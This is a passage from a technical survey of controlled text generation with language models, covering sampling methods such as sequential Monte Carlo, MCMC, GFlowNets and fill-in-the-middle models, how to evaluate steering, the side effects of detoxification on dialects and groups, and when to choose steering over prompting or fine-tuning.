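The scores are accuracies, except for the molecules, which are scored on a standard measure of drug-likeness. Some of the gain comes from the checks, which the model alone doesn't have. A better test of the algorithm is to compare it with weighted sampling that uses the same checks but no resampling. On three of the four tasks, sequential Monte Carlo matched or beat that method with a tenth of the particles. The slower checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

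Loula and colleagues also estimated how close each method's output was to the target distribution, using one representative problem per task. Methods without the weight correction were significantly further from the target on all four problems. But the correction made only a modest difference to accuracy, so on these tasks, sampling in the wrong proportions hurt accuracy less than leaving out the checks did.

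Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, tested the writing of ordinary prose with awkward requirements, such as an exact number of characters or a given word in a given position. GPT-4o wrote a short program for each task, and Llama 3.2 1B wrote the text under the program's control. GPT-4o-mini rated the text's coherence out of 10.

| Method | Valid sentences | Coherence | Valid paragraphs | Coherence |
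|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 4% | 9.00 | 60% | 7.78 |
| Draft and check | 11% | 8.61 | 79% | 8.21 |
| Weighted sampling | 87% | 5.30 | 80% | 6.25 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.71 | 88% | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement on sentences came from programs that force the required words or lengths. Resampling mainly made the results more readable, since it discards particles where a forced word fits badly. OpenAI's o1, a much larger reasoning model, produced valid sentences 95% of the time with a coherence score of 7.66.

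On one task, using more than eight particles made the results worse. The sentence had to contain certain words, which were improbable under the general prompt that supplied the weights. Resampling after every word therefore removed the particles that had just used one of them. Grand and colleagues say that longer steps, each ending at a required word, would easily avoid this. But GPT-4o usually wrote word-by-word programs, even after seeing an expert's example.

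When the condition is yes-or-no, like the grammar rules in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), a check on the unfinished text can keep or remove a particle but can't rank the particles that remain.

### Learning the twist

For many attributes, there is no rule for judging an unfinished text, so Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network to compute the twist $\psi$. Training raises $\psi$ on the beginnings of texts that approximately follow the target and lowers it on the beginnings that the current steered model produces. The twist is correct when the two groups match. They used the method to vary the sentiment of reviews, fill gaps in text, and elicit a model's undesirable outputs for use in safety training.

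This requires examples from the target, which are scarce when the attribute is rare. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) studied the problem with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The task was to generate toxic stories, with the target distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(\text{toxic} \mid x)^\beta$. Rejection sampling provided exact samples for comparison.

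| Strength $\beta$ | Drafts accepted | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.913 |

The middle row is the ordinary Bayes' rule target. Even with perfect sampling, the classifier gives stories only a 38% chance of being toxic on average, because the model writes mildly suspicious stories much more often than plainly toxic ones.

For $\beta = 10$, Kim and colleagues ran twisted sequential Monte Carlo, trained the language model on the output, learned a new twist for the new model, and repeated the cycle. To keep the target the same, they multiplied each text's score by its probability under the original model and divided by its probability under the new one. Training changes the language model's weights, so this method no longer steers a fixed model. The stories came closer to the target's toxicity with each round, and the method needed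 fewer particles.

The KL divergence of the target from the proposal fell from 7.971 nats to 7.030 after one round and 7.016 after two. For the original model, the same divergence is at most about 6.5 nats, because in the formula for $D$ in the previous section the acceptance rate contributes 7.4 nats and the average toxicity subtracts at least 0.9. If the measurements are comparable, even the last proposal was further from the target than the original model was. This direction of the divergence heavily penalizes a proposal that misses some kinds of story, so the learned proposals probably made toxic stories common but covered too few kinds.

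### Finishing the draft to see how it turns out

A program with enough compute can estimate a twist without training. It has the model finish a partial text several times, scores these *rollouts* and averages the scores. The average is an unbiased estimate of the completion probability, and more rollouts make it more accurate.

Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, extended 16 particles in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for math and science. A reward from unit tests or a trained grader set the weights. After resampling, the program tried rewriting the last block of each duplicate with a low reward, using two rollouts per version to decide whether to accept the change. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

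| Method | Math (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rewards | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| The same, with rollouts and rewriting | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on math | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit the lookahead for the difference between the second and third rows, but the second method also lacks the rewriting, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. They also report that best-of-n leveled off at 73% on a subset of the coding problems, while their method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. That comparison unfairly favors their method, which could run unit tests, whereas best-of-n ranked drafts by the model's own likelihood.

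The rising accuracy doesn't show that the output approaches one exact distribution. To save computation, the program uses different targets for the weighting and rewriting steps and rewrites only some of the particles, so it loses the convergence guarantee of ordinary sequential Monte Carlo.

### Revising a whole draft

Another family of methods starts with a finished text and changes it repeatedly. These methods belong to Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC. In the most common version, Metropolis–Hastings, the program proposes a new draft $x'$ and accepts it with probability

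$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')\,p(a \mid x')\;q(x \mid x')}{p(x)\,p(a \mid x)\;q(x' \mid x)}\right)$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from the current draft $x$. If it rejects the change, it keeps $x$. The unknown constant $p(a)$ cancels, and after enough rounds the drafts follow $p(x \mid a)$.

A simple proposal is to cut the text at a position chosen at random, independently of the text, and let the model write a new ending. The model's probabilities then cancel too, leaving only the ratio of the scores. If the summary has a log probability of −20 given the old draft and −18 given the new one, the program always accepts the new draft. If the new value is −22, it accepts with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. Occasionally accepting a lower-scoring draft keeps the method from simply climbing to the highest score.

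Running enough rounds can take a long time. If a story goes wrong in its third sentence, the program has to cut there and discard everything that follows, including the parts that worked. A later cut keeps more of the text but can't fix the mistake. He, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*. When good texts form separate groups, the chain can stay in one group and never find the others.

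Their remedy, a form of *replica exchange*, keeps drafts of many lengths at once. Each proposed swap removes the last chunk of a longer draft and adds a new chunk to a shorter one, and the method accepts or rejects both changes together. This lets new openings gradually grow into full texts and replace the old ones. In tests on math problems, replica exchange and sequential Monte Carlo both gained more from extra computation than best-of-n or ordinary MCMC did.

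Random changes are mostly bad ones, and gradients can suggest better ones. Each token enters the model as a vector $e$. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log score with respect to the vector at position $i$, replacing the token there with $v$ changes the log score by roughly

$$(e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot g_i$$

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every possible single-word replacement. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and replacing a word isn't a small change, so a correct sampler still has to accept or reject each proposal with the formula above. Langevin methods move all the word vectors at once and must turn them back into words afterward, which can undo the guarantee of correct sampling. Gradient-based methods also need a differentiable score, which a unit test doesn't provide. Single-word replacements rarely change a plot, because changing "lost" to "found" in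 one sentence can contradict the others.

Some users may want only the most probable text with the attribute. Finding it is a search problem, where more computation leads to a single text instead of a distribution. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2024), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found the most probable output of LLaMA-7B for 1,000 prompts, and for 70.7% of them it was an empty string. They explain that the probability of a good answer to an open question is split among a vast number of wordings, while an empty answer has only one form. With translation and story models, requiring a given length nearly always produced fluent text unless the length was too short. But exact search with this condition was so slow that they stopped at 12 tokens.

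### A simpler model beside the large one

For conditions on words and format, a program can calculate completion probabilities with a simpler helper model, as TRACE does with its hidden Markov model and token weights. This also works for any condition that a *finite automaton* can check. A finite automaton is a machine that reads the text once and stores only which of a fixed set of states it is in.

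Take a helper with two hidden states, "outdoors" and "indoors". It writes "dog" with probability 0.10 outdoors and 0.01 indoors, and stays in the same state 90% of the time. To find the chance that "dog" appears in the next two tokens, work backward:

- With one token left, the chance of missing the word is 0.90 outdoors and 0.99 indoors.
- With two left, it is 0.90 × (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.818 outdoors, and 0.99 × (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.90) = 0.971 indoors.

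The word therefore appears with probability 18% if the scene is outdoors and 3% if it is indoors. If the large model gives equal probability to moving the scene outside and keeping it inside, weighting the two options by these probabilities makes going outside six times as likely as staying inside, well before the word appears.

An automaton that requires five words must track which of them have already appeared, which gives 32 possible combinations. With 1,000 hidden states and up to 400 tokens remaining, the table has about 13 million entries, and the program fills it once per request. The program can then block any token that would make the condition impossible to meet, so the finished text always complies.

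As with TRACE, the proportions are only approximate for the large model. A larger helper reduces the error, and using the helper's answer as a twist in sequential Monte Carlo removes it in the limit of many particles. *LatticeBridge* (2026) combines an automaton with sequential Monte Carlo in this way for structured text. It builds the guidance from required pieces supplied with each request instead of from an attribute classifier.

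### Training a model to do the inference

All this work starts again with every request. The alternative is to do it once, during training, so that the model afterward writes a suitable text in a single pass. **These methods change the model's weights.**

*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet learns to generate each text with probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for texts with the highest reward. If the reward is $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from $p(x \mid a)$.

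It reaches that goal by comparing texts that differ in length. Let $z$ be a text so far, $zv$ the same text with token $v$ added, and $R$ the reward for stopping there. Training pushes the new model $q$ toward

$$\frac{q(v \mid z)\;q(\text{stop} \mid zv)}{q(\text{stop} \mid z)} = \frac{R(zv)}{R(z)}$$

If the longer text has three times the reward, writing $v$ and then stopping should be three times as likely as stopping now. The full training loss applies the same comparison to every pair of stopping points in a text. The loss needs no examples from the target, and the training texts can come from any source, including old attempts.

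Hu and colleagues compared GFlowNet training with reinforcement learning in a small experiment. They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. It strongly favored some numbers, with a KL divergence of 3.37 nats from a uniform distribution. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but didn't remove this skew, because every valid number received the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001 nats.

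They then trained a model to fill a gap in five-sentence stories. Given the first three sentences $X$ and the last one $Y$, the model had to write the fourth, $Z$, which is often the turning point. The reward was $p(XZY)$, the probability of the whole story under a GPT-2 already trained on this kind of story. They used 900 stories for training and 100 others for testing.

| Method | Similarity to the original sentence (BERTScore) | GPT-4's rating |
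|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.094 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 0.184 | 3.4 |

The GFlowNet did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same stories, probably because the reward made it account for the ending. But the scores in the table measure resemblance to one human-written sentence, not closeness to $p(Z \mid X, Y)$. The missing text was also only one sentence long. Finding text with a high reward during training is harder when the text is longer, and Hu and colleagues call this exploration an open problem.

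More training can bring such a model closer to the target, but a user can't improve a single answer by waiting longer. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) measured the gap that remained after training a model to shift the properties of the molecules it generates. At moderate strengths, the model achieved only 50–54% of the shift that exact sampling would have given. At high strengths, best-of-n on the same model with the shift set to zero gave a better balance between the property and KL divergence, but used $n$ times the compute.

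A model can also learn to fill gaps in a text through ordinary training on rearranged documents. *Fill-in-the-middle* training puts the beginning and end of a document first and the missing middle last, so that a left-to-right model sees both sides before writing the middle. A reverse-order model such as 2-TPG can handle a fixed ending, but not a fixed opening at the same time. Any-order models are the most flexible because they learn to predict a text's tokens in many different orders.

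This flexibility hurts performance. In *Simplifying the Modeling of Arbitrary Conditionals in Natural Language*, Lu, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, and the one trained on random orders failed on every test. A version restricted to left-to-right order had a perplexity of 18.8 on ordinary text, close to the 17.9 of a standard model.

AC-GPT keeps the left-to-right order and can start from an existing model. It copies the known tokens, wherever they occur in the text, and puts the copies at the front, labeled with their original positions, so that every other token can use them. The copies are necessary because each layer of a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the third token is known and the model has to predict the first two. The original third token contains information about the second, so if the first token could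 attend to it, the model would have access to the second token before predicting it. The copies avoid this problem because they contain information only from known tokens.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B this way on Wikipedia text and compared it with the same model after standard fine-tuning:

| Known tokens | Standard perplexity | AC-GPT perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.64 | 6.81 |
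| Blocks scattered through the text | 6.64 | 5.62 |
| The beginning and the end | 6.36 | 6.26 |

Knowing scattered tokens lowered perplexity by 15.4%, and the gain was similar for models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Knowing the end of the text lowered perplexity by less than 2%. Lu and colleagues suggest that training on more gaps of this kind might help. The gain may also be small because an ending gives little information about words far from it. Since the model learned from Wikipedia, it approximates how Wikipedia text continues, not the original model's conditional distribution.

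### A 300-word story from one sentence

Suppose the task is to write a 300-word story (about 400 tokens) whose summary is "A lost dog finds its way back to its family's old house". Suppose also that the probabilities for this summary are the same as in the earlier example, so the target is 20 nats from the model's ordinary output.

**Best-of-n** would fail on ordinary drafts, because a hundred of them would almost certainly include no story that fits the summary. Putting the summary in each draft's prompt fixes this. A hundred prompted drafts take 40,000 tokens, and several will probably fit. However, keeping the highest-scoring draft favors a story that states the summary outright.

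Weighted sampling could in principle correct for the prompt by multiplying each draft's score by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the prompted model. But the prompt also changes the style. If the change in style adds only 0.05 nats per token, that is 20 nats over 400 tokens, and the user needs hundreds of millions of drafts again.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** needs a score for each partial story, and asking for a summary of an unfinished story favors openings that give the ending away. Two rollouts (sampled completions) after each sentence would take about 128,000 tokens for 16 particles and 20 sentences, compared with 6,400 for the stories themselves. The early rollouts would also be nearly useless, since two random endings to an opening about a dog will probably both fail to match the summary. Resampling on such noisy scores could leave all 16 particles with the same arbitrary opening. A learned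 twist would avoid the rollouts but would need training on many summaries.

**Draft revision** could rewrite the ending of a prompted story until the dog gets home. With the same 134,400 tokens, it could try about 670 new endings of average length. It would rarely change the premise, because a new opening discards the whole story. Gradient-guided changes might replace "barn" with "house" but wouldn't change the plot so that the dog gets home.

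A tractable helper could guarantee that a story contains the words "dog" and "house" and is exactly 300 words long, but not that the dog reaches the house, because no automaton of reasonable size can check a plot.

**GFlowNet training** could use $p(x)\,p(s \mid x)$ as its reward, and the trained model would then write the story in one pass. But a 400-token story is far longer than the one-sentence gaps in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and early in training almost every attempt would receive almost no reward. Starting from a model that already writes from summaries would help.

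**Fill-in-the-middle models and AC-GPT** condition on words inside a text, but the summary isn't part of the story. The user could write a first sentence in which the family moves away and a last one in which the dog lies down on the old porch, but that rules out every other version of the story. Someone could also train AC-GPT on online posts that end with "TL;DR:" and a recap. The summary would then be future text, and the model could write the story that comes before it. Known endings gave only a small gain on Wikipedia, though, so the summary might not affect the story much.

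## Checking whether steering worked

A steering method can raise its attribute score without bringing the text any closer to what the user wanted. A reliable test takes six steps:

1. Choose the prompts in advance and generate unsteered text from them.
2. Steer at several strengths, from zero up to the point where the text breaks down.
3. Score the attribute with a judge that had no part in the steering.
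4. Measure fluency and diversity.
5. Have people read samples without knowing which method wrote them.
6. Look for damage to properties that nobody intended to change.

### Prompts and the unsteered baseline

The same method can look strong or weak depending on the prompts. *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports steering GPT-2 toward positive sentiment from two sets of openings. The first set contained only "My dog died" and "The food is awful", and the second contained the 15 openings from the PPLM paper, such as "The lake". A classifier gave unsteered continuations an average 27% chance of being positive on the first set and 51% on the second. At its best settings, PPLM raised these averages to 53% and 76%. The gain was about 25 points both times, but the steered scores alone would make PPLM look much more effective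 on the second set.

Sampling settings also change the baseline. On the two hard openings, unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 22 with top-k sampling at k = 10 and 58 at k = 200. The steered and unsteered runs should therefore use the same sampling settings and text length. Dathathri and colleagues used the same random seeds for both, which reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

### What each measure misses

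Repetition can give a text a good (that is, low) perplexity. Suppose the first half of a text has a perplexity of 40, which is ordinary for GPT-2 in these tests, and the second half repeats one word that the model predicts with probability 0.9 each time. The second half has a perplexity of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, so the whole text has a perplexity of √(40 × 1.11) ≈ 6.7, far lower than a good text would have.

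Perplexity can also make readable text look bad. In the PPLM sentiment test, GPT-2 tuned with reinforcement learning had a perplexity of 217, compared with 42 for PPLM's steering without ranking. Yet people rated the tuned model's text more fluent, at 3.31 out of 5 versus 2.79.

The usual measure of diversity, Dist-n, is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of sequences. It falls as the sample grows because later texts repeat many of the same words. If ten texts contain 1,000 words, 400 of them different, ten more from the same model might add 1,000 words but only 200 new ones. Dist-1 would then drop from 0.40 to 0.30, although the model hasn't changed. Dathathri and colleagues attribute CTRL's higher scores in their topic test to this effect, since they had one CTRL text per opening and three from each other method. Comparisons need equal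 numbers of texts of equal length. Even then, nonsense can score well, because random words rarely repeat.

A few trigger words can be enough for a classifier to label a text as having the intended attribute. In Gu and colleagues' test, one of PPLM's samples began "My dog died when I gave him a wonderful surprise gift!" It contains words that suit a positive review, such as "wonderful", but few readers would call a sentence about a dog's death cheerful.

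The risk is greater when the judge resembles the steering method. Gu and colleagues' sentiment judge was trained on the same collection of film reviews as GeDi's helper model, which may have favored GeDi. For topics, they counted words from the lists used for steering. On the military topic, PPLM's best texts averaged 3.06 listed words and FUDGE's 1.82, but human raters rated FUDGE higher for relevance (49.6% compared with 41.0%). Raters saw the two methods' texts in separate batches, so this comparison is rough. Still, counting words doesn't distinguish "tank" the vehicle from "tank" the container.

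People also disagree with one another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people picked the best of four continuations. On sentiment, the researchers agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They also warned against testing a model with the same people whose choices trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their habits. On summarization, their models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labelers liked the results, possibly because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

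### When people and a classifier disagree

The sentiment test in the PPLM paper used human judges and a separate classifier trained on different film reviews from the ones used for steering.

| Method | Right sentiment, people | Right sentiment, classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| PPLM with ranking | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% |
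| GPT-2 tuned with reinforcement learning | 13.3% | 77.8% |

The last row covers only positive sentiment because Ziegler and colleagues had tuned the model only for that. The classifier accepted 35 of the 45 texts and people accepted 6, although another table in the paper implies 12. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 64–87% for the classifier and 6–26% for people.

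Part of the gap arises because the classifier must label every text either positive or negative, so a neutral text passes about half the time. This explains why unsteered GPT-2 scored 52.2% with the classifier but only 19.3% with human raters, who could answer "neither". But the gap for the tuned model is 64 points, about twice as large, so the classifier's lack of a neutral option doesn't explain all of it.

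Another difference is that the classifier scored each text alone, while the human judges saw it next to a PPLM text and said which was more positive. A mildly positive text could therefore lose every comparison. However, the judges could also answer "both", and they evidently did so with CTRL, where the two methods' scores add up to 147%. That is possible only if they accepted both texts in nearly half of the pairs. The tuned model succeeded in 6 of 45 pairs, so the judges can have answered "both" in at most 6. If 35 of its texts had been plainly positive, they should have given that answer much more often.

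Dathathri and colleagues also used the tuned model outside its training conditions. Ziegler and colleagues used a 774-million-parameter model for their main results, but their public code supports only a 124-million-parameter version. They trained their models to add 24 tokens to book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens, whereas Dathathri and colleagues gave the tuned model openings of two to five words. This could explain why people found its text unconvincing, but not why the classifier accepted it.

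Finally, the tuned model may have learned to use words that score well without making the text positive. In a related result, Ziegler and colleagues found that 77% of the time, people preferred a model trained on human choices to one trained on a sentiment classifier's scores. A classifier's scores can therefore differ from people's judgments of what is positive, even under the original training conditions.

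The published figures can't separate these causes. Asking people to rate each of the 45 texts on its own would show how much of the gap comes from the paired comparison.

### Strength against fluency

Measuring how much fluency a method loses as control increases requires testing it at several strengths. Gu and colleagues ran PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts at many strengths and plotted perplexity against the average probability that the text was positive. For all four methods, perplexity rose as the text became more positive. They fitted a straight line to the smooth part of each curve. PPLM's line had a slope of 136.7, so perplexity rose by about 13.7 points for each increase of 10 percentage points in that probability.

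| Method | Slope, two hard openings | With the remedy | Slope, 15 openings | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.7 | 56.8 | 127.1 | 56.8 |
| GeDi | 82.2 | 36.5 | 94.4 | 53.1 |
| FUDGE | 72.5 | 17.7 | 53.6 | 36.7 |
| DExperts | 64.5 | 29.8 | 68.4 | 45.4 |

The two identical figures for PPLM may be a copying error in the paper. The results on the 15 openings are better for comparing the four methods because all of them used top-k sampling with k = 10, whereas k ranged from 10 to 200 on the two hard openings. On the 15 openings, FUDGE lost the least fluency for each gain in positivity, and PPLM lost the most.

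Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to steering at the wrong moments. In one example, PPLM was steering GPT-2 toward the military topic, and the text so far said that the potato was "one of the world's first". GPT-2's own candidates for the next word included "crops" and "vegetables", but PPLM produced "war", and the text later degenerated into "war war for war".

Their remedy changes the strength at every token. In its simpler form, it uses a list $W$ of words associated with the attribute and replaces the fixed strength $\lambda$ with

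$$\lambda_i = \frac{\lambda}{\tau} \sum_{w \in W} p(w \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and the probabilities come from the unsteered model. For PPLM on the military topic, $\tau$ was 0.01. If the listed words have a total probability of 0.002, the method steers at a fifth of the usual strength, and if they have 0.03, it steers at three times that strength. In the potato example, the new version wrote "major crops" and brought in the British navy later, at a point where GPT-2 itself already favored words like "army" and "navy".

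The remedy more than halved the slope for all four methods on the hard openings, but people saw less improvement. They rated how well each text fitted the request, from −1 for a text that contradicted it to 1 for a close fit. At the best settings, the average rating rose from 0.09 to 0.23 for FUDGE, from 0.04 to 0.10 for PPLM, from 0.13 to 0.19 for GeDi and from 0.16 to 0.18 for DExperts. All these ratings are close to zero, so even the improved methods often failed on these openings.

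Fluency ratings rose by 0.30 points for PPLM and by at most 0.05 for the others. Differences as small as 0.05 mean little, because the raters often disagreed about fluency. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.30 to 0.41 for fluency and 0.56 to 0.85 for the attribute. The researchers chose each method's best setting after seeing its results, so the best scores probably overstate performance somewhat.

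To reduce toxicity, the remedy is applied in reverse, so it steers harder when the model is about to write a toxic word and hardly at all otherwise. At the best settings, this lowered DExperts' perplexity from 33.8 to 20.8 but raised average toxicity slightly, from 29.1% to 30.9%. The word-list version depends on finding suitable words, and Gu and colleagues say their approach works poorly for attributes such as clickbait, which no list captures.

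### Side effects on dialects and groups

Two studies from 2021 looked for damage that toxicity scores don't reveal. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how well detoxified versions of GPT-2 predicted harmless tweets written by people. One set of tweets was in African-American English, a second contained equivalents in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and a third mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

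PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity is an average per token, so the difference compounds. Over 20 tokens, an extra factor of about two per token makes a tweet more than a million times less likely.

The gap between dialects widened as steering became stronger. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets as on their equivalents. With GeDi at the strongest setting in the test, it was almost 400 times as high. That figure probably overstates what a user would notice, because a few tokens with almost no probability can push perplexity very high. Xu and colleagues used a power of 0.3 for their main comparison because perplexity was nearly infinite at GeDi's usual power of 30.

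Crowdworkers' judgments confirmed the direction of the effect. They compared continuations from plain GPT-2 and the detoxified models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the detoxification methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations went off topic more when the prompt was in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for staying on topic half as often on those prompts as on the ones in White-Aligned English.

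Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same pattern after filtering the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, raised the loss by 0.17 on the least toxic test documents and by 0.9 on the most toxic, which was partly the aim. But it also raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, although the original model's losses on the two were almost equal (3.414 and 3.412). The increase was larger for sentences about marginalized ethnic groups than for those about European Americans, and largest for those about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The loss also rose more on African-American English tweets than on White-Aligned ones, widening an existing gap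 (5.53 compared with 4.77).

Xu and colleagues trace these effects to the labels that detoxification methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse targets minority groups, so their names appear often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and steering then makes the language model avoid them. Xu and colleagues expect similar effects when steering sentiment, because sentiment data is also biased.

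The same bias distorts the scoring. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, and asked people to check its ratings. After strong detoxification, most texts it rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. Of the texts from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". By Perspective's scores, this model had a 22% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 25 tries after African-American English prompts, compared with 14% after prompts in the other dialect. People who rated 100 continuations per dialect found no clear difference.

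Loss can miss the damage, too. Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about actresses and accepts everything else. The model's output now contains such texts about a hundredth as often. But for a text of $n$ tokens, Welbl and colleagues showed that a filter which accepts every text with probability at least $\epsilon$ can't raise the loss per token by more than

$$\frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

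With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046, which looks negligible. A small gap in loss therefore isn't evidence of fairness, although a large one is evidence of bias. Generating many texts and counting how often each group appears would show what this filter does.

Later work has mostly tested whether detoxification works equally well for different groups of people. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (2022) combined detoxification with bias reduction and tested the combined method on 2,019 prompts in each of two dialects, African-American and Standard American English. The chance of toxic output was 78.7% for GPT-2, 24.0% for DExperts and 17.0% for the combined method, which also had the lowest toxicity in each dialect. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) reports that its method reduced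 toxicity evenly across 13 demographic groups. These results don't show whether a model can still write about these groups, or in their dialects, as well as before.

Removing toxicity can also change the tone. *AraDetox* (2026) is a collection of harmful Arabic posts that language models rewrote without the abuse. Sentiment classifiers rated 72–75% of the originals as negative. That share fell most in rewrites in Modern Standard Arabic, while rewrites in dialect kept more of the original emotion. Steering generates new text instead of rewriting existing posts, but testers should still check whether reducing toxicity has also removed criticism and anger.

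### Satisfying the classifier without controlling the text

Gradient steering can succeed according to its own classifier and still have almost no useful effect on the text. Bing and Shao (2026) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Control*, using models controlled only through a short list of numbers, called a code. During training, an encoder turns a restaurant review into a code. Small classifiers learn to predict four attributes from the code (sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense), and a language model learns to reproduce the review using the code.

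A user who wants a new review has no text to encode, so a program has to find a suitable code. The most direct way is to adjust the code along the classifiers' gradients, here for 50 steps, until the classifiers give the requested labels. Bing and Shao call this classifier inversion.

The classifiers accepted the resulting codes, and the measurements taken during training showed no problem. But when separate classifiers scored the finished reviews, the four language models averaged between 41.5% and 46.9%. Guessing would average 42.5%, because three of the attributes have two values and one has five. Without that baseline, 45% could be mistaken for partial success. Reading the output would have quickly exposed the problem, since the text was often repetitive or not a review at all. A language model judge rated none of 20 samples a fluent review.

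The search had moved the codes outside the training range, three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. The classifiers still gave the requested answers for these codes, but the signal to the language model was far too strong. In Llama 3.2 1B, the inverted codes changed the activations about 40 times as much as codes from real reviews did.

Adding a penalty for leaving the normal range raised accuracy to 57.4% with GPT-2 and 52.8% with Llama. Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method, training a small network to predict the average code for each combination of labels and using its prediction directly, with no gradient search. On the same test, this reached 67.7% with GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama. On combinations missing from the training data, classifier inversion reached 48–53% for three of the models, slightly better than guessing, and the small network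 reached 56–70%.

Bing and Shao limit their claim to models controlled through a code of this kind. PPLM may not fail for the same reason, because it has two safeguards that plain inversion lacks: the KL penalty and the mixing with the original probabilities. But in earlier results that Bing and Shao quote from the same benchmark, PPLM scored 42.5% and FUDGE 41.7% on an unseen combination of attributes, which is also no better than guessing.

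### Symptoms and first remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The text repeats one word from the list | Too much strength, or one common word dominates the list | Lower the strength, stop steering after the first tokens, or give rare words more weight |
| Attribute words appear where they make no sense | The same strength at every token | Steer less where the unsteered model gives those words little probability |
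| Perplexity is low but the text is dull | Repetition is easy to predict | Count repeated phrases and read samples |
| One method seems much more diverse | Fewer or shorter texts | Recalculate with equal numbers and lengths |
| The classifier approves but readers don't | Trigger words, or no "neutral" label | Use a judge trained on other data, and have people rate texts one at a time |
| The score is no better than the baseline | Too little strength, or a steering signal that doesn't reach the text | Work out the score for guessing, then increase the strength in small steps |
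| The steering classifier is satisfied but the text is broken | Activations or codes far outside their normal range | Measure the distance from ordinary values and penalize it |
| Toxicity falls but text about some groups gets worse or disappears | Biased toxicity labels | Compare matched prompts for each group, count mentions, and correct the labels |
| Results are good on one set of prompts only | Those prompts already favor the attribute | Report the gain over unsteered text on new prompts |

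## Choosing between steering, prompting and fine-tuning

A steering method that passes every check may still be the wrong choice, because a user can also prompt for the attribute or fine-tune the model. In a 2021 comparison on GPT-2, steering did better than fine-tuning. Instruction-tuned models have since made prompting the better starting point for most attributes. Fine-tuning is worthwhile mainly when someone needs the same attribute in a lot of text, or needs a skill the model lacks.

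### The options side by side

| | Prompt | Next-token reweighting | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text only | Logits at every step | Weights | Weights, or a provider that offers training |
| Data | None, or a few examples | A word list, 650 comments (DExperts) or 10 million samples (FUDGE) | Two prompts, or about a hundred examples | From 72 examples to 63 million tokens in the tests below |
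| Set-up | Writing the prompt | None for a word list, 3 to 16 GPU hours for DExperts' toxicity models | One pass over the examples | A training run |
| Extra time per token | A longer prefix to read | 10% for TRACE, 98–255% for DExperts | One addition per chosen layer | None |
| Strength | Only through wording | A number | A number | Fixed when training ends |
| Combining attributes | Ask for both | Add the adjustments, which may conflict | Add the vectors, which may interfere | Train on both |
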